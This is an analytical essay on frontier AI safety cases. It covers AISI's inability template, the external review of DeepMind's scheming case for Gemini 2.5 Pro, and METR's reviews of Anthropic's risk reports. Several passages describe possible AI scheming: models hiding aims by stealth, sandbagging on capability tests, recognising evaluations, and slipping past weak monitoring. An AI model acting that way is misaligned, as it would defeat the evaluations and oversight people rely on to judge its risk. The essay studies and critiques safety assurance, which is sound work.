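Goemans and colleagues, a team from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote the inability template. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks that risk into specific ways the model could cause harm. One example is helping someone without security training attack critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in the field. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so evaluators instead use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. Experiments with people of different skill levels indicate what score would amount to real help for an attacker. If the model scores below that level even after evaluators have given it tools and extra training to bring out its full ability, the template uses the result as evidence that the model cannot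 provide that help.

The template's diagram includes defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or the step from its evidence to the claim. One defeater is that commercial pressure to release the model might lead evaluators to choose tasks it does badly on. The suggested remedy is to have outsiders validate the tasks or to adopt a common standard for them. This makes Leveson's criticism part of the safety case, so a reviewer can ask what the developer did about it.

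The template does less to address problems nobody has thought of. It needs a claim that evaluators have considered every relevant aspect of the substitute tasks, and another that they have identified every important reason a model might score below its real ability. It leaves both as assumptions without evidence. These gaps are at least visible, unlike those in the Nimrod's safety case. Goemans and colleagues say that uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

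Feakins and colleagues found a more specific fault in the claim about new kinds of cyberattack, which rests directly on evidence with no argument in between. The evidence is monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan. All three concern how the developer would react to an attack, so without an argument about how quickly the harm would spread, they don't show that the risk is acceptable.

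AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* says that confidence in these arguments should fall as test scores approach the danger thresholds, because small errors in the tests or thresholds then matter more. A model might also deliberately underperform on the tests. Clymer and colleagues also predict that an AI system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities an inability argument has to rule out. Developers would then need arguments about safeguards or the model's own behaviour, for which the evidence is much less developed.

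By 2025 AISI was describing safety cases as most useful for decisions inside companies. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, proposes a process in which a writer sends the safety case to a red team, which can reject it before it reaches the decision-maker. The paper also states that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". Requiring adversarial review improves on ordinary practice, but if the company employs the writer, the red team and the decision-maker, all three have the same interest in releasing the product. The proposal does allow a third party to do the red-teaming.

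AISI's own use of the method is less exposed to this problem, because AISI has no model to sell and loses nothing when a sketch fails. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, explains that its team on autonomous systems first maps how control over an AI system could fail, using fault trees and STPA, the hazard analysis method Leveson developed. The team then sketches safety cases to find gaps in the safeguards, and builds tests for the capabilities that would exploit them. Leveson also recommends doing the hazard analysis first. AISI says its alignment researchers use sketches to find holes in current approaches too. However, the success of sketches as research tools is not evidence that developers will be equally frank about their own products.

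### Too easy to write, or too hard?

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that the tests before release are only one step. AI researchers have instead tended to argue that a model is safe because nobody found a serious problem at the end. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could produce the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave described. Their alternative covers development, deployment and later monitoring. For weapons knowledge, for example, a developer would have to account for what was in the training data as well as how often the finished model refuses requests.

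Leveson would agree with nearly all of this. In 2023, she and Thomas were still criticizing the practice of arguing for safety after building the system. Starting early also helps with bias, because a developer can still change the design easily and has less at stake in a favourable answer. But most frontier models build on earlier ones that the public already uses, and people can come to believe that a new version is "safe anyway" before its development begins.

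Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, that frontier safety cases examine a model's capabilities in isolation from the setting where it will operate. A test for bioweapons knowledge would not reveal that a hospital system sometimes recommends a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. They want a safety case for the whole system, including the people who use it. This would cover hazards that capability tests miss, but the company that trains a general-purpose model often doesn't know everywhere it will be used.

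Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made essentially the same argument as Leveson's first, apparently independently. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply describes good practice, but Greenblatt is concerned about what happens to people assigned to argue for safety.

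Oliver Habryka, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, had the opposite worry when he commented on a draft of Clymer's paper. He thought developers would obviously fail to make a comprehensive safety case, and that their failure would reflect the method more than AI. He expected the same result if anyone demanded an airtight argument that a computer network was secure or that a bank was free of fraud. He suspected that people worried about AI liked the format because it put developers at a disadvantage, which struck him as slightly underhanded. Clymer replied that writing out claims and assumptions would still be clarifying, since his own intuitions had often been wrong.

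Leveson says that people can always find an argument that a system is safe, and Habryka says that they never can. The outcome depends on how strict the reviewer is, since one who accepts any plausible argument will pass a dangerous system and one who insists on closing every gap will pass nothing. The structure of a safety case does not determine how strict a reviewer should be, and for AI there is no body of past decisions to learn from. Buhl and colleagues accept that strict review could block sufficiently advanced systems, which they say developers should not deploy until an adequate safety case is possible. Habryka's objection has some force if safety cases are used to impose that policy without saying so, but much less if a government adopts it openly.

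Reviewers must understand a safety case's argument to apply any standard to it, and this may be getting harder. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Now that releases are rushed and AI helps to write the documents, a coherent safety case may exist without anyone understanding it. To address the problem of officials who sign without reading, they propose that the decision-maker should have to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and should also list what they do not understand. They worked through the method on a fictional robotics company and on a published argument that advanced AI would kill everyone, but have not yet tried the tests of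 understanding on real decision-makers.

### Could regulators require the safety work instead?

The argument against rules for AI is strongest for design rules. Electrical codes and requirements for fire walls draw on long experience of what fails, but there is little such experience with frontier AI, which also has no standard design. Buhl and colleagues extend the argument to rules that require particular tests or training techniques, because these rules could be out of date before a regulator finished writing them.

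This objection mostly doesn't apply to the kind of prescription Leveson prefers, as in MIL-STD-882, because it specifies the safety tasks but not the method for doing them. A regulator could require the same tasks of an AI developer today without knowing which safeguards work. AISI's use of fault trees and STPA shows that the analysis is possible in at least one area.

Under MIL-STD-882 the customer approves the safety plan, and the Defense Department can refuse to buy a missile. No customer has comparable power over a company that builds a general-purpose model on its own initiative, so a regulator would have to take that role and would need the expertise for it. A second difficulty is that someone must decide at the end of the process whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Completing a list of tasks does not settle that for an AI model, so the developer or the regulator will have to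 give reasons.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines the two approaches. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it commits them to a set process of identifying, analysing and reducing risks, and names four that they must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions. A signatory therefore cannot leave cyberattacks out of its analysis just because the results are awkward. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and must then send the EU's AI Office a report, effectively a safety case, justifying its conclusion that the model meets them.

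## What have outside reviews of AI developers' safety arguments found?

Anyone can test Leveson's first argument against a published safety case. If authors overlook evidence against their conclusion, a competent outsider who looks for it should find important omissions. Few AI developers have published anything detailed enough for this test, but Google DeepMind and Anthropic have, and outsiders have reviewed documents from both.

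### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 DeepMind researchers published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims by deception. The conclusion follows from two premises. The first is that a misaligned AI (one with aims its developers did not intend) would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini lacks at least one of these. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests on substitute tasks.

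*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that case by six outsiders with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and model evaluation. Each worked about a day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise they relied on public documents. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then mapped ways the model could cause severe harm, checked every step of the argument, and wrote three counter-cases. Following Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

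The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method devised by John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, who was on the review team. It aims for a safety case in which no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Reviewers list the argument's defeaters, which are reasons it might be wrong. The developer must then resolve each one, or openly accept it as a remaining risk and explain why that risk is tolerable.

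One of DeepMind's supporting claims, for example, was that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers doubted this because of the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The update caused this harm without stealth, because it went out through a trusted channel and ordinary checks failed to stop it. DeepMind could answer the doubt by showing that Gemini has no access to such a channel, or that checks on its work would catch a change that dangerous. The "threat modelling and examples" DeepMind had offered consisted of a short paragraph about how well oversight of employees had worked in the past.

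CrowdStrike's outage was an accident, and someone trying to cause one deliberately might have more to hide. The reviewers' other example is weaker. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million, less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But one good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen.

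The reviewers had to choose that threshold because DeepMind's paper never defined severe harm. The paper also didn't specify whether the safety case covered the model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards, or whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees. The top claim seemed to cover severe harm of any kind, but the argument dealt only with misalignment. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case was meant to include honest mistakes, or a person misusing a model that was also scheming.

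Given these concerns, Barrett and colleagues found moderate support only for a much narrower claim, that Gemini did not reliably show stealth at the level of top humans on the tasks DeepMind had designed. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness. They did not find that Gemini was dangerous. They also pointed out that planning and situational awareness make a model more useful, so DeepMind was working to build some of the abilities its safety case depended on Gemini not having. The safety case should have explained what would make it expire, but did not.

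This partly supports Leveson's prediction. The routes to harm that need no stealth are the kind she expects authors to miss. But DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself and released its tests for others to use, and the reviewers called the safety case unusually explicit. DeepMind failed to explain why the defeaters it had listed were acceptable. People can look for contrary evidence, find some, and still keep their original conclusion. It is also unclear whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on deployment or published it only as research. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which makes some of the gaps look worse than they would in a research paper.

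### What the review could not settle

An outside team that sets out to show a system is unsafe is a good remedy for the authors' bias, but it is also biased. It will probably find gaps in any document, and nobody has tested how this team would have judged an excellent safety case.

Leveson's worry about expertise also remains. Many of the concerns were evident at the first reading, before the structured analysis, and reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work spotted them more readily. The reviewers' expertise, rather than Assurance 2.0, may therefore explain much of what the review found. The review took about four person-months for one round of comments on one argument. At that rate, one round on each of the four risks named in the EU's code of practice would take 16 person-months per model. A developer could shorten this by sharing its own risk analysis, which the DeepMind reviewers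 had to reconstruct.

The reviewers also tried to measure how strongly the test results supported DeepMind's claims. The usual measure is a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a model without stealth always fails a stealth test, while a model with stealth fails half the time, because it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) or the test is badly designed. One failure then has a ratio of 2. Five failures have a ratio of 32 if the tests are independent, but if a model with stealth sandbags on either all five or none, the ratio is still only 2. DeepMind's stealth tests were not fully independent, and the reviewers thought any probabilities they assigned would be highly subjective, so they reported their verdicts in words.

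Barrett had encountered this problem earlier with other colleagues. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), they applied Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyber misuse and found it difficult to put a number on confidence in the top claim, although trying to do so could improve the safety case. This matters for any regulator that sets a numerical limit on risk, because a developer may be unable to say how likely it is that its own argument is wrong.

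### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that serve much the same purpose as safety cases. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is based on eight numbered claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that Anthropic's threat analysis is sufficient. The section also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

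Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section in October for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

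Leveson complains that people can argue for safety whether or not a system is safe, so a weak argument for a conclusion that is probably true fits her thesis. If Anthropic's methods would have given much the same reassurance about a more dangerous model, that reassurance is poor evidence about this one, even if this one is safe. The Nimrod also landed safely for years with a fuel outlet just ahead of a hot duct. METR's own reason for thinking the risk is low is a form of inability argument, so it will weaken as the models improve.

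The review does not show that confirmation bias made the argument weak. Nobody has good methods for ruling out misalignment, so unbiased authors might have produced equally weak evidence, though I would expect them to draw a less confident conclusion from it. The internal report also included some of the unfavourable evidence. It contained examples, withheld from the public version, that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

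METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to showing the bias directly. It covers the February report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even 16 such answers would be compatible with a 40% chance.

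The survey also described one set of questions as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five employees nevertheless gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic followed up with those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the follow-ups.

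If a company asks people to reconsider only when their answers are unwelcome, the results can shift only toward the answers it wants, even if everyone is honest. Some of the other eleven might also have changed their minds if asked. METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but probably would not have done so based only on the evidence in the original report. It also relied on its own tests and on the model's months of public use without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research.

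### Access and independence

METR is independent of Anthropic, but Anthropic decided what METR could see. For the October review, the company gave Jurkovic and colleagues only its internal risk report, and they describe the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could also veto or redact the review. It did neither, but readers who see only published reviews cannot know what a veto might have removed. During the February review, Anthropic let METR announce that a review was under way, which helps because people would notice if the review never appeared.

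By November METR had much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster.

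| Review | What the reviewers saw | What the developer could do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind's scheming case | Public documents | Comment on a draft | Important gaps, weak support for the broad claim |
| METR, automated research, February report | The report, survey questions, summaries of follow-ups and other internal material | Redact or veto | Conclusion probably right, evidence inadequate |
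| Jurkovic and colleagues, misalignment, August report | The internal report only | Redact or veto | Conclusion probably right, report inadequate for confidence |
| METR, automated research, August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Redact | Risk low, warning threshold plausibly crossed |

The reviewers with the most access were also the least able to publish the evidence that persuaded them. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, considers this a serious problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders need to see the evidence partly so that they can judge the evaluators, and that otherwise a company could get away with hiring friendly ones. She also thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying safety cases, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too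 imprecise to confirm or refute. She would prefer that outside investigators form and test their own hypotheses about the risk. DeepMind's use of "severe harm" without a definition supports her point about imprecision. Her proposal would also help with the problem Leveson raised, since the developer would no longer choose the questions, though investigators would still need its cooperation to answer many of them.

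In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that companies will probably not produce much better safety cases in time. The cases he has in mind would show convincingly that the risk of an existential catastrophe is very low. If extremely capable AI is only a few years away, he expects companies to have too little time to secure their models against the strongest attackers or to rule out scheming. He also doubts that a company facing competition would stop on its own because it could not make such a case. Leveson's concern is that people who write safety cases convince themselves their systems are safe, whereas Greenblatt expects companies to go ahead without being convinced. The October review fits his prediction fairly well, because Anthropic was already using models for which METR found the assurance inadequate.

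These findings come from a few reviews of documents that two companies chose to publish, with no comparison group. The reviews show that outsiders can find serious faults in AI safety arguments, but they don't show that another format would have had fewer. Nobody has given similar reviewers a hazard analysis of the same model, prepared under a standard such as MIL-STD-882, and compared the findings. The faults in Anthropic's survey, for instance, were in how the company collected the evidence, so the same survey could have misled readers of a hazard log just as easily. A regulator could have prevented some of these faults by requiring neutral wording, a finer answer scale, and the same follow-up for everyone.
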